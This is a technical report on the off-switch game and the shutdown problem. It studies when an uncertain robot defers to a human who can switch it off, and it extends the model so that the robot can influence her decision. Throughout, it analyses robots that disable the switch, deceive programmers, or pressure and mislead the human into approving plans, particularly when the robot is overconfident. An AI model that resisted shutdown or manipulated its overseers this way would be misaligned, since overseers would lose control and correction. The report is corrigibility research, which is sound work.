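# Off-switch games and the assumption that the robot cannot influence the human's shutdown decision

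## The off-switch game and why an uncertain robot defers

The off-switch game is a mathematical model of a robot and a human who can switch it off, though the robot can also stop her from doing so. Researchers use it to work out when letting her decide best serves the robot's own objective. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at Berkeley (2016) set out the game in *The Off-Switch Game*, which appeared in the proceedings of an international AI conference in 2017. Their main result is that a robot that aims to benefit the human but is unsure what she wants has a reason to let her switch it off, because her decision is evidence about whether its plan is good.

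The result assumes that the human considers the robot's plan and answers, and that nothing the robot does can change her beliefs, her errors or her speed. In practice, advertisers, colleagues and software all change what people decide, so it matters how much of the result still holds if the robot can too.

### The shutdown problem

The off-switch game grew out of a worry about goal-directed machines. A machine will achieve less of almost any objective once it is switched off. A machine that always picks the action with the highest expected value under a fixed objective therefore has a reason to keep running, even if survival is not part of that objective.

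*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) turned this worry into a design problem. The philosopher Elliott Thornley divides it into three requirements. The agent should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, should not try to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. The second requirement causes most of the trouble. In the paper's model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or leave it, and the agent acts again, so its first action can change the probability of a press. Suppose the designers give the agent its ordinary objective if the button is not pressed, and a fixed reward for shutting down if it is. If the reward is too low, the agent will go to some trouble to make a press less likely, for instance by deceiving the programmers. If the reward is too high, it will go to some trouble to cause a press,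 for instance by behaving badly enough to alarm them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines a theorem of Thornley's with a similar structure. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers its prospects without a press will reliably prevent one, and an agent that prefers its prospects after a press will reliably press the button itself.

Soares and colleagues briefly considered making the agent unsure of its own objective, but doubted that this would be enough. Their example was an agent that must maximise people's inner satisfaction and does not yet know whether opiates or stimulants produce more of it. Such an agent would be keen to find out, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. In the off-switch game, the robot is instead uncertain about what is good for the human, and her use of the switch is evidence about this.

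### The rules and the payoffs

The robot has a plan whose value to the human is U, on a scale where a switched-off robot is worth 0. She is therefore better off with the plan if U is positive and with the robot off if U is negative. The human can judge U when the time comes, although she could not have written her preferences down in advance. The robot has only a belief about U, in the form of a probability distribution over its possible values. It may be uncertain about her preferences or about the world. For example, she may know something the robot doesn't that makes the plan disastrous.

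The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human, for example by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can wait, telling her what it proposes to do and letting her allow or stop it. Her choice affects the outcome only if the robot waits.

| The robot's move | Payoff if the human would stop the plan | Payoff if the human would allow the plan |
|---|---|---|
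| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | U |

Each entry is the payoff to both players, so a plan that lowers the human's payoff by 10 also lowers the robot's by 10. The robot gets no separate reward for staying on.

Games with this kind of common payoff are called assistance games. The human and robot share the human's payoff, but the robot is unsure what it is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), often shortened to CIRL, introduced the version this report treats as the original. In CIRL, the reward depends on a hidden parameter that the human observes and the robot does not, though both know how likely each value was at the start. In every round both players act, see what the other did and collect the same reward. The robot shares the human's payoff without adopting her tastes, so if it sees her head for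 the coffee machine each morning, it should learn to get her coffee, not to want coffee itself.

A general assistance game can be very large. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which traces the idea to earlier work on "hidden-goal" decision problems, tackles one with roughly 10^400 possible goals. The off-switch game is much smaller, with one round, one unknown number and one yes-or-no answer from the human.

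### The incentive to defer

How attractive waiting is depends on how the human decides. Her decision rule, π, gives for each value of U the probability that she lets the plan go ahead. If the robot waits, then with probability π(U) the plan runs and both players get U, and otherwise both get 0. Averaged over the robot's belief, waiting is worth E[π(U)U], where E stands for the expected value. Acting at once is worth E[U] and switching off is worth 0, so the best alternative to waiting is worth the larger of those two. The incentive to defer, Δ, is the difference:

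Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

When Δ is positive the robot does best to wait, and when it is negative the robot does better to act or to switch itself off. Subtracting the larger of two numbers is the same as taking the smaller of two differences, which gives a second form:

Δ = min{ E[−U(1 − π(U))], E[Uπ(U)] }

The first term is the advantage of waiting over acting at once, which comes from the plans the human stops. The second is the advantage of waiting over switching off, which comes from the plans she allows.

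Suppose the robot believes that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the human is rational, meaning that she allows the plan whenever U is zero or more and stops it whenever U is negative, then waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the bad outcome never happens. So Δ = 6 − 2 = 4. The second form also gives 4, because waiting beats acting by 0.4 × 10 = 4 and beats switching off by 0.6 × 10 = 6, and Δ is the smaller of these.

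Theorem 1 in the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues generalises the example. If the human is rational, Δ is never negative. If the robot also assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, Δ is strictly positive and waiting is the only best choice.

The proof compares waiting with the robot's two alternatives, acting at once and switching itself off. Waiting and acting at once lead to different outcomes only when the human stops the plan. A rational human does this only when U is negative, so waiting avoids a loss. Waiting and switching off lead to different outcomes only when she allows the plan, which she does only when U is zero or more, so the robot loses nothing by waiting. Waiting therefore does at least as well as either alternative whatever U turns out to be. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting has a higher expected value than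 either alternative.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this reasoning as exactly analogous to a standard theorem on the value of information, a well-known version of which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Suppose someone choosing among several actions can first learn, without giving anything up, which of several possibilities is true. She can always ignore the answer, so on average the chance to learn cannot leave her worse off, and it leaves her better off if some possible answer would change her choice. A robot that defers to a rational human in the off-switch game is in the same position, because the human's answer reveals the sign of U. The robot carries out the plan after a yes and is switched off after a no, which is the best outcome in each case.

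### Why the incentive fades as the robot becomes sure

Information is less useful to someone who is already confident of the answer. In the +10/−10 example, let p be the robot's probability that the plan is good. With a rational human, Δ is 10 times the smaller of p and 1 − p. It peaks at 5 when p is 0.5, then falls to 4 at p = 0.6, 1 at 0.9, 0.1 at 0.99, and 0 at certainty. Theorem 1 holds for every value of p, so even a very confident robot has a reason to wait for a rational human. But when the margin is only 0.1, a small drawback or flaw in asking her could outweigh it.

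Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the same effect for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution. The incentive grows with the spread of the belief and shrinks as the plan's expected value moves away from zero in either direction. For example, if the expected value is 2, Δ is about 3.1 with a standard deviation of 10 and less than 0.01 with a standard deviation of 1.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the effect of making the robot more uncertain in a variant of the game where it first receives a noisy reading of what the human wants. If the designers make the robot distrust that reading more than it should, its incentive to wait rises, but past a certain point the human gets less out of the robot because it makes poor use of what it has observed. She gets the most when the robot is as uncertain as the evidence warrants, and she loses more from exaggerated uncertainty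 when the robot has more actions to choose from.

At the far end is a robot with no uncertainty at all. Its belief puts all the probability on one value of U, so the averages drop out of the formula for Δ. If U is positive, the best alternative to waiting is to act, and Δ = π(U)U − U = −U(1 − π(U)). If U is negative, the best alternative is to switch off, and Δ = Uπ(U). Neither expression can rise above zero. They reach zero only if the human is certain to allow the good plan, or certain to stop the bad one. This is Corollary 1: when the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the human is rational, and even then it merely ties with the best alternative. (The formula that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues print at this step appears to have its two cases interchanged. Taken literally it would make Δ zero or more for every human, rational or not, which contradicts the corollary.)

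If a robot is certain that U = +10 and the human allows such plans nine times in ten, it expects 9 from waiting and 10 from acting, so Δ = −1. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same result by treating the human's answer as a signal to the robot. If the robot has no uncertainty and the human's choices are noisy, deferring yields a weighted average of the plan's value and the value of being off, which is always below the larger of the two when they differ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not find this surprising, since a robot that really knew what was good for the human ought to guard against her mistakes. But a robot that is certain and wrong makes the same calculation.

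### Neth's objection

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2025) raises two objections to the step from the value of information to deference.

Neth's first argument is that a robot might not value information. Good's theorem applies to agents that maximise expected value and are certain to revise their probabilities by the standard rule, conditionalisation, when they learn something. Some decision rules give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and agents that follow them sometimes turn down free information because evidence can mislead. Exact conditionalisation is also computationally intractable, and an agent that sees any chance of failing at it will, in some situations, expect to do better by declining free information. Neth's reply to the suggestion that designers avoid unusual decision rules is that many people care especially about the worst case and may want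 their machines to do so too.

This argument has little force against the game as written, though. After the robot waits, the human's answer takes effect without the robot having to update on it. If the human is rational, waiting does at least as well as the alternatives for every possible value of U, so any decision rule that respects that kind of dominance will favour waiting, whether or not the rule maximises expected value. Neth himself notes that the objection from information aversion applies to a version in which the robot hears the answer and then makes its own choice.

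The second argument is a more serious objection. Deferring differs from learning the human's answer, because a robot that defers gives up the option of hearing a no and going ahead anyway. That option is worthless if the answer is perfectly reliable, but it can be worth more than the answer itself if the answer might mislead.

Neth builds his case on an example of Stuart Russell's, one of the game's four authors, in which the robot considers booking an expensive hotel for the human. The robot thinks every value of U between −10 and 90 equally likely, so it is 90% sure that she would like the hotel. Booking outright is worth 40. Waiting for a rational human is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, since 45 is the average value of the hotel if she likes it. The incentive to defer is only 0.5. Now suppose that with some small probability ε her answer is the opposite of what she really prefers, because the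 line is bad, or because she is lying or deceiving herself. Waiting is then worth 0.9(1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1ε × 5, or 40.5 − 41ε. That falls below 40 once ε passes about 1.2%. (In the +10/−10 example, where the robot is much less confident, ε would have to pass 40%.)

At ε = 2%, waiting is worth about 39.7. A robot that could hear the answer and then choose for itself whether to book the hotel would get 40, because it would book even after a no, when it would estimate the average value of booking at about 2.8. This robot loses nothing by listening and satisfies every condition of Good's theorem, but it still does not defer.

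Theorem 1 still holds, because it assumes a rational human and so rules out misleading answers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had claimed only that the robot has an incentive to defer when the human is "not too irrational". They also acknowledge that the human's use of the switch is the robot's only source of information in the game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of other sources as a third condition for deference, alongside well-calibrated uncertainty in the robot and sufficiently rational decisions by the human. Neth argues that uncertainty about the human's preferences does not secure deference by itself.

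Neth considers several replies. Designers might build the robot to ignore the possibility of misleading answers, but it would then do badly at any task that needs a good model of people, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy. Failures of deference might be rare, but people misreport what they want quite often, and a single irreversible mistake could be catastrophic. The strongest reply is that a robot with good grounds to think the human's answer mistaken should not follow it. Neth accepts this for a robot whose starting beliefs are reasonable, but he worries about robots whose starting beliefs are not. The game was attractive because designers who could not specify the right objective could rely on the robot to defer anyway. Once answers can mislead, whether the robot defers depends on its starting beliefs about what people want, which are presumably just as hard to specify. Russell has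 imagined a plan that halts climate change but turns the sky permanently orange as a side effect. A robot confident enough that people would accept the trade, and slightly doubtful of their answers, would go ahead without asking.

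## What the game holds fixed about the human's decision

The misleading answers Neth describes come from a bad phone line or the human's own confusion, and the robot does not cause them. The original game likewise assumes that nothing the robot does changes how well or badly the human decides.

Modellers call a decision like this exogenous, meaning that it comes from outside the part of the world they are trying to explain. The human's decision could be exogenous in two ways, and the off-switch game depends on the difference. It might be a chance event, like a lightning strike, with no connection to whether the plan is good. Or it might follow a rule that responds to her preferences but that the robot's actions cannot change. From here on, "exogenous" refers only to the second kind of decision, and "chance event" refers to the first.

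### A chance event and a fixed rule

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work through the chance event to show that it would ruin their result. Suppose the human allows the plan with probability q, whatever the plan is worth. Waiting then has an expected value of

qE[U] + (1 − q) × 0 = qE[U]

and the robot's best alternative is worth max{E[U], 0}. A fraction of E[U] can never exceed the larger of E[U] and 0. In the +10/−10 example, E[U] is 2, so leaving the matter to a fair coin is worth 1 and acting at once is worth 2. A coin that came up yes 99 times in 100 would still give only 1.98. If E[U] were −2, the fair coin would give −1 and the robot would do better to switch itself off. Waiting can tie with the best alternative if E[U] is exactly zero, or if the coin always gives the answer the robot would have chosen anyway, but it can never win. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with the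 earlier work of Soares and colleagues, where the best that designers could achieve was a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

The off-switch game avoids the problem by letting π depend on U. A standard identity shows how much this contributes:

E[π(U)U] = E[π(U)] × E[U] + Cov(π(U), U)

The product on the right is the expected value of approving plans at random, at the same rate as the human. The covariance measures the extent to which her approvals go to the better plans. In the example, a rational human approves 60% of the time, so random approval at that rate would be worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Waiting for her decision is worth 6, so the covariance accounts for the other 4.8. Without it, the robot would have no positive incentive to defer.

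The rule π takes only U as input, so it does not depend on anything the robot does or says. Larger assistance games are less restrictive. *AssistanceZero*, for example, trains an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, using a fixed model of the human that predicts her next move from her goal and the current state of the building. The assistant can affect what she does by changing the building. If it builds a wall too high, she may break one of the blocks, and the assistant then infers the right height and removes the rest. But it cannot change the rule that links what she sees and wants to what she does. Because that rule is fixed, finding the best assistant becomes a planning problem for one agent.

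A fixed rule gives less protection when the human's decision depends on a state the robot can change. If that state includes what the robot has told her or how tired she is, the robot can steer her decision without changing the rule. The off-switch game rules this out because U is the rule's only input and the robot cannot change U. The important assumption is therefore that nothing under the robot's control affects her decision.

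### What else the game leaves out

The human in the game also knows what she is deciding about. If she allows the robot's plan, the rules guarantee that the robot carries it out "as promised".

If the robot can choose what it tells the human, the game needs a separate guarantee of honesty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adds messages from the robot to a version of the off-switch game. It gives the robot five objectives in order of priority, with truthfulness ranked above the robot's ordinary task. The robot scores +1 for truthfulness if everything it says is true and −1 if anything is false, and the objectives are weighted so that no gain on the task can make up for a lie. This guarantee is incomplete because a robot also scores +1 if it says nothing, or says only the true things that favour its plan.

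The off-switch game also assumes that the human is paying attention. *The Oversight Game* (2025) sets out a wider model in which the robot chooses between acting and asking, and the human chooses whether to oversee it. The off-switch game is the special case where she always oversees when the robot asks, and her oversight can only result in permission or shutdown. The game also assumes that her answer arrives in time to make a difference and that waiting for it doesn't reduce the payoff. Finally, it assumes that she is well informed. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) notes that almost all earlier analysis of the shutdown problem assumes that the human fully observes the environment.

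Even reformulations about communication tend not to let the robot send messages. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, the human sends a message about her preferences, and the robot reads it before choosing its action. She has no incentive to lie to the robot, and the game does not address whether the robot would lie to her, because the robot cannot send messages.

The robot usually cannot influence the human's preferences either. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a human and an assistant who must learn to work together over many rounds. Her preferences can differ from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. The paper also proves fundamental limits on learning when her preferences can depend on earlier rounds, as they would if the assistant's behaviour changed what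 she wanted. These limits are for the worst case, in which an adversary chooses her preferences, and do not describe how a real person's preferences would change.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge most of these simplifications. They present the game as a stand-in for messier situations, which might involve communication, deception and physical coercion, and believe that their main insight about uncertainty would carry over. The possible extensions they list include a cost for disabling the switch, a human who is unsure of the robot's plans, and more options for the robot. They also acknowledge that the robot's only source of information about the human's preferences is her answer.

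The original paper's informal description of the robot's moves also leaves some room for influence, meaning any effect of the robot's behaviour on whether the human gives a shutdown command. Acting at once stands for anything that prevents her from switching the robot off, "by whatever means". This arguably includes talking her out of using the switch every time, so the original analysis would already cover a robot that could do that. But none of the three moves describes a robot that only makes her somewhat more likely to approve its action.

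### Two ways for a bad plan to go ahead

Suppose the plan is bad and the robot carries on unless the human commands it to stop. The plan can then go ahead because she gives no command, or because she gives one and the robot disobeys:

P(continues | bad) = P(no command | bad) + P(command | bad) × P(disobeys | command, bad)

Perfect obedience prevents only the bad plans that go ahead because the robot ignores the human's command to stop. If the human misses 20% of bad plans and the robot ignores 10% of her commands, bad plans go ahead 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28% of the time, and perfect obedience reduces this to 20%. But if the obedient robot persuades her often enough that she misses 60% of bad plans, then 60% go ahead, more than twice as many as with the robot that sometimes disobeyed but didn't influence her decisions.

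Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, illustrate both routes with a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot might respond to a request to stop by opening a new chat window, or it might shape the conversation so that she never makes the request. Their definition of obedience covers only what happens after she makes a request, whatever led her to make it. A separate condition, vigilance, holds if she requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, given her information. The causal model behind these definitions can also be used to describe manipulation, which a later section covers.

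If a researcher issues the shutdown command herself and counts how often a system complies, she can measure disobedience but not whether the system would have stopped a user from giving the command.

In the off-switch game, a robot that waits for the human's decision cannot disobey it, because the decision takes effect automatically. A bad plan then goes ahead only if the human allows it. A rational human never does, and a human who errs does so at a rate the robot cannot change.

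### Letting the robot change the rule

Now suppose that a waiting robot can change π. The rest of the game, including U, stays the same, so the robot can affect what the human decides but not what is good for her. The derivation below is this report's own.

If the human is rational and informed, the robot gains nothing from the power to influence her decision. Whatever rule she follows, π(U)U is never more than max(U, 0), because multiplying U by a probability cannot increase a gain or turn a loss into one. So no influence can raise the value of waiting above E[max(U, 0)], which is 6 in the example, and a rational human already achieves that. Changing her decisions can only do harm, and the reasoning behind Theorem 1 still holds.

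A human who errs leaves some room for improvement. Suppose, as in Neth's argument, that she gives the wrong answer with probability ε. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.4 × ε × 10 = 6 − 10ε

Suppose also that the robot can put pressure on her by nagging, flattering or alarming her. With probability λ the pressure works and she says yes whatever the plan is like. Otherwise she decides as she would have done anyway. Her new rule is (1 − λ)π(U) + λ, and waiting is now worth

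(1 − λ)E[π(U)U] + λE[U]

The robot cannot save the pressure for good plans, because it does not know which plans are good. The expected values in the example are:

| Her error rate ε | No pressure (λ = 0) | Half pressure (λ = 0.5) | Full pressure (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

The values in each row change linearly from left to right, so the robot does best by applying either no pressure or as much as it can. The direction of change reverses at ε = 0.4, the same limit that Neth's argument gave for deference in this example, because full pressure and a disabled switch both let every plan through, giving E[U] = 2.

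Pressure to say no works in a similar way. It moves the value of waiting towards 0, so the robot gains from it only if that value is negative, which in the example requires an error rate above 0.6. In general, the robot gains from some kind of pressure exactly when Δ, calculated for an unpressured human, is negative, which is also when it already had a reason not to defer.

Pressure also multiplies the covariance between her answer and U, which made her decision useful, by 1 − λ. At full pressure the covariance is zero, and her decision is a chance event in the sense described earlier. Anyone who later looks at her answer also learns less from it. If she errs 20% of the time, an unpressured yes raises the probability that the plan is good from 60% to about 86%. A yes under half pressure raises it only to 69%, and a yes under full pressure leaves it at 60%. This loss doesn't matter to a robot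 that plays only one round, but a robot that expected to meet her again would have some reason to keep her answers informative.

As long as the robot can disable the switch, pressuring the human can't improve the best result it can achieve, because whenever pressure helps, disabling the switch helps at least as much and works every time. Pressure becomes important when engineers have made the switch impossible to disable. If the human then errs half the time, waiting quietly is worth 1 and switching off is worth 0, but a robot that can apply half pressure gets 1.5. The robot therefore still has a reason to interfere with the human's decision. Locking the switch may also make the problem harder to notice, since a disabled switch is visible, while a human who was pressured into saying yes looks like one who agrees.

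The calculation assumes that pressure does her no harm apart from its effect on the decision. Most people dislike being worn down, and a robot that shared her payoff would count this against pressuring her if it knew about it. In the half-pressure case the gain is only 0.5, so a modest dislike would outweigh it. But the gain grows with the stakes. If the plan were worth +1,000 or −1,000, the gain from half pressure would be 50, and her dislike of nagging might be no greater.

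### When informing her pays more

Besides pressing the human, the robot can influence her decision by helping her decide well. In the example, waiting is worth 6 − 10ε, so each percentage point off her error rate adds 0.1 to the payoff, whatever the initial rate. If she errs half the time, a clear explanation that cuts her error rate to 0.3 raises the value of waiting from 1 to 3, while full pressure would raise it only to 2. If a weak explanation cut the rate only to 0.45, waiting would be worth 1.5, and the robot would do better to press her. Either kind of influence can therefore give the higher shared payoff, depending on how much the robot can improve her judgement.

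Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, give an example in which the robot does best by exposing its own failures. The robot is an assistant that tries to install software on a remote machine and succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment that is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. The machine keeps no log by default, so she can't tell whether the installation worked. Running the experiment anyway is worth −0.5 on average, so she does better not to run it and get 0. If the assistant turns logging on before the installation, she can run the experiment only when the software works, which is worth 0.5 on average, so the best assistant turns logging on. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant observes nothing the human doesn't, there is an optimal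 pair of strategies in which the assistant never withholds information.

That theorem concerns a human who plays optimally. If she makes mistakes, telling her less can sometimes help. In another example from the paper, she chooses between two settings for a command. The wrong setting is worth 0, and the right one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which says only which setting is better. She makes more mistakes when the options look close in value. With the manual, half of her choices are between 1 and 0, and she gets 27% of those wrong. With the summary, she always compares an average value of 4 for the right setting with 0 for the wrong one, and she errs only 2% of the time. The expected payoff is about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so an assistant that shares her payoff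 withholds the manual.

The assistant chose what to show the human by predicting how she would react, and it would choose the most effective kind of pressure the same way. Few people would object to a helpful summary, but a rule against all influence would forbid it, and a robot can't ask the human for permission without telling her something.

*AssistanceZero* claims that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the robot's payoff depends on what the human wants and not on the feedback she gives. This is an advantage over assistants trained on human ratings, which can earn good ratings by fooling the raters. A robot in an assistance game gains nothing from the human's approval itself, and if she decides well, it gains nothing from deceiving her. But her approval also determines whether the robot's plan goes ahead, so if the robot thinks she decides badly, it can have a reason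 to obtain that approval by deception, for what it takes to be her own good.

### A robot that is too sure of itself

So far the robot's belief about the plan has been correct, so its calculation favored pressuring the human only when pressure raised the human's expected payoff. If the robot is overconfident, its calculation can favor pressure even when pressure does not raise that payoff.

Suppose the true probability that the plan is good is 0.6, as before, and the human errs 20% of the time, but the robot believes the probability is 0.9. The robot then calculates that waiting for her unpressured answer is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 = 7, and that full pressure is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, so it pressures her. In truth, waiting is worth 4 and full pressure is worth 2. The robot halves the value of the arrangement to the human while expecting to increase it, without touching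 the switch or disobeying a command.

If the robot believes that the plan is good with probability p, waiting is worth 10(p − ε) and full pressure is worth 10(2p − 1), so pressure looks better whenever her error rate ε is greater than 1 − p. The robot therefore presses her for a yes when it thinks she is more likely to be wrong about the plan than it is. At p = 0.6, she would have to err more than 40% of the time. At p = 0.9 the threshold is 10%, and at p = 0.99 it is 1%, an error rate that few people could stay below on a difficult question.

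Overconfidence does not inflate the apparent value of informing her in the same way. Cutting her error rate from 0.2 to 0.15 adds 0.5 to the value of waiting, whatever the robot believes about p. The overconfident robot would then value waiting at 7.5, which is less than the 8 it expects from pressure. It would leave the decision to her only if it could reduce her error rate to 10%. A robot that knew the true odds would not have pressed her, and would have calculated that the better explanation raised the value of waiting from 4 to 4.5.

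Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that an overconfident robot would be "difficult to correct". In their game, such a robot bypasses the human, and designers could respond by protecting the switch. Here, protecting the switch would not change the outcome, because the robot waits for the human's answer but has already made sure of what it will be. More evidence about the plan might still bring the robot's belief back towards 0.6. But if its model is misspecified, so that learning cannot correct the error, the robot will keep pressing her.

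## A human who makes mistakes the robot cannot affect

Even a robot that has accurate beliefs and cannot influence the human's decision can have a reason not to defer to her, because she may be bad at deciding. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone. They think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. The car has little doubt that it should drive safely to the school. If something were wrong with its driving, the child could hardly work out what it was or whether stopping would help. The argument depends on the child's limited reasoning, so it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

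When the human's decision rule is fixed but imperfect, the robot has to weigh its own uncertainty against her mistakes.

### The noisily rational human

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the mistakes with the rule

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures the noise in her decisions. At β = 0 she is rational, and as β grows her answers come closer to coin flips. A human who follows this rule is called noisily rational. She errs at random, but less often when more is at stake. With β = 5, she gives the wrong answer 45% of the time when the plan is worth +1 or −1, and 12% of the time when it is worth +10 or −10. (Many papers call her Boltzmann-rational, and some define β the other way round, so that a higher value means fewer mistakes.)

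Theorem 2 gives the incentive to defer when the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|P(correction)

A correction is a decision that overrides the robot's best guess. If μ is positive, the robot would act if left to itself, so the human corrects it by stopping the plan. If μ is negative, the robot would switch itself off, so she corrects it by allowing the plan. The second term, |μ|P(correction), is the expected loss from these corrections if they came at random, since each would then replace the robot's choice with an option that is worse by |μ| on average.

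The first term is what the robot gains because the human's corrections are not random. The slope of her decision rule, π′, measures how much more likely she is to allow a plan when its value rises slightly, and E[π′] is the average slope under the robot's belief about U. For a normal belief, σ²E[π′] equals the covariance between her decision and U, which gave the robot its reason to defer in the original game. The robot can have a positive incentive to defer only if the average slope is positive, meaning she tends to allow better plans more readily.

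For a noisily rational human, the average slope is E[π(1 − π)]/β. It is small if β is large, because her answers then depend little on U. It is also small if she is so predictable that π is close to 0 or 1 for nearly every value the robot considers likely, because the robot learns little from an answer it already expected.

The table applies the theorem to a robot that expects the plan to be worth 2.

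| Spread of the robot's belief (σ) | Δ with a rational human (β = 0) | Δ with β = 5 | Δ with β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.76 | −0.94 |
| 10 | 3.07 | 2.11 | 0.22 |

The very uncertain robot still defers when β is 20, although the human is then wrong 38% of the time even about plans worth +10 or −10. The fairly confident robot would gain almost nothing from a rational human's answer, so it stops deferring once the human makes more than a few mistakes.

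The toddler's car is an extreme version of the top row. If the car's expected value for the ride is 10, with σ = 2, and the child's β is 20, the first term is about 0.05 and the second about 3.8. The child would stop the ride nearly four times in ten, almost always by mistake. If a robot's expected value for its plan is exactly zero, the second term vanishes, and the robot defers to anyone who does better than chance.

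The noisily rational rule limits the expected loss from the human's mistakes. A human who faces a plan worth U gives the wrong answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(|U|/β)), and a wrong answer loses |U|. The expected loss is the product of the two, which peaks at about 0.28β when |U| is about 1.3β and then falls towards zero. Waiting for a noisily rational human is therefore worth at most about 0.28β less than waiting for a rational one, however high the stakes. In Neth's hotel example, by contrast, the human misreports her preference with the same small probability whatever the hotel is worth to her, so the expected loss grows in proportion to the stakes. The case for deferring on important decisions therefore relies on the assumption that people make fewer mistakes when more depends on the answer. That may hold for careless slips, but people also panic, or misunderstand a plan because it is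 large and complicated.

### Other beliefs and other kinds of mistake

Theorem 2 assumes that the robot's belief is normally distributed and that the noisily rational human errs in only one particular way. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) aim to remove both restrictions. Because game theory deals with rational players, they model the erring human as a rational player with a random utility function. With some probability she maximises her true utility function, and otherwise she maximises the same function with every sign reversed. She has only two options, so maximising the reversed function means choosing the wrong one, and this model can represent any rate of error.

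In their version of the game, chance first picks the value of the plan and then picks which of the two utility functions the human has. The robot sees neither. If she has her true utility function, she and the robot want the same thing. If she has the reversed one, her gain is the robot's loss. Wängberg and colleagues then group together all the positive values of U and all the negative ones, and conclude in their main theorem that five statistics settle the robot's choice:

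- the probability p that the plan is good, meaning that U is zero or more;
- the probability that the human allows the plan if it is good;
- the probability that she stops it if it is bad;
- the average gain G from a good plan;
- the average loss L from a bad one.

Write a for the probability that she allows a good plan and s for the probability that she stops a bad one. Acting at once is worth pG − (1 − p)L, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth

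paG − (1 − p)(1 − s)L

(The formula printed in the theorem has s where this one has 1 − s, but the proof uses the right version.)

The theorem separates two kinds of mistake, blocking good plans and allowing bad ones. Suppose again that a plan is worth +10 or −10, and the robot is 90% sure it is good. Acting at once has an expected value of 8. If the human blocks 20% of good plans but catches every bad one, waiting is worth 7.2, so the robot bypasses her. If she allows every good plan but misses 20% of bad ones, waiting is worth 8.8, so the robot defers. It would still defer if she missed 99% of bad plans, because waiting would be worth 8.01. A confident robot can therefore have an incentive to defer to a human who almost never stops anything, even though her supervision would prevent hardly any harm.

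The theorem is less general than Wängberg and colleagues claim. They say that it covers any decision rule that depends on U, but the proof multiplies the chance of a right answer by the average value of the plan. That step is valid only if the human's error rate is the same for slightly good and very good plans, and likewise for slightly bad and very bad ones. A noisily rational human doesn't meet this condition. Suppose good plans are worth 1 or 19 with equal probability, and β is 5. She allows the first kind 55% of the time and the second kind 98% of the time. Good plans are worth 10 on average and she approves 76% of them, so the value of her approvals calculated from the five statistics is 7.6 per good plan. The true value is about 9.6, because most of the plans she wrongly blocks are worth little. The five statistics therefore understate the value of waiting for such a human, and would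 overstate it for one who makes more mistakes when the stakes are high.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* criticises the model on other grounds, arguing that a human who minimises her own utility is artificial and that the robot never learns anything about what she wants. The first criticism matters little when there are only two options, since the reversed utility function then just represents a wrong answer. The second is more important, because the robot's uncertainty must have a source.

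### A robot that learns her preferences from noisy answers

In the signalling game, the robot's uncertainty is what remains after it has studied choices the human made earlier. In the paper's risotto example, the human tells the robot that she prefers 6.5 units of butter to 3.5, 7 to 5, and so on. The robot uses these comparisons to estimate how much she would like any amount, with a margin of error. It then proposes a recipe and chooses whether to use it, keep the old one, or ask her. Her earlier comparisons and her final answer are both noisy, because she adds a normally distributed random error to the value of each option before comparing them. This is close to the noisily rational rule.

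The main proposition confirms that an uncertain robot defers to a rational human, and that a certain robot never does best by deferring to one who errs. If the human errs and the robot is uncertain, whether the robot defers depends on its beliefs about the plan and how error-prone the human is. A robot must therefore be uncertain to defer to a human who makes mistakes, but uncertainty is not enough. For example, the fairly confident robot in the table above is uncertain about the plan and still refuses to defer when β is 5.

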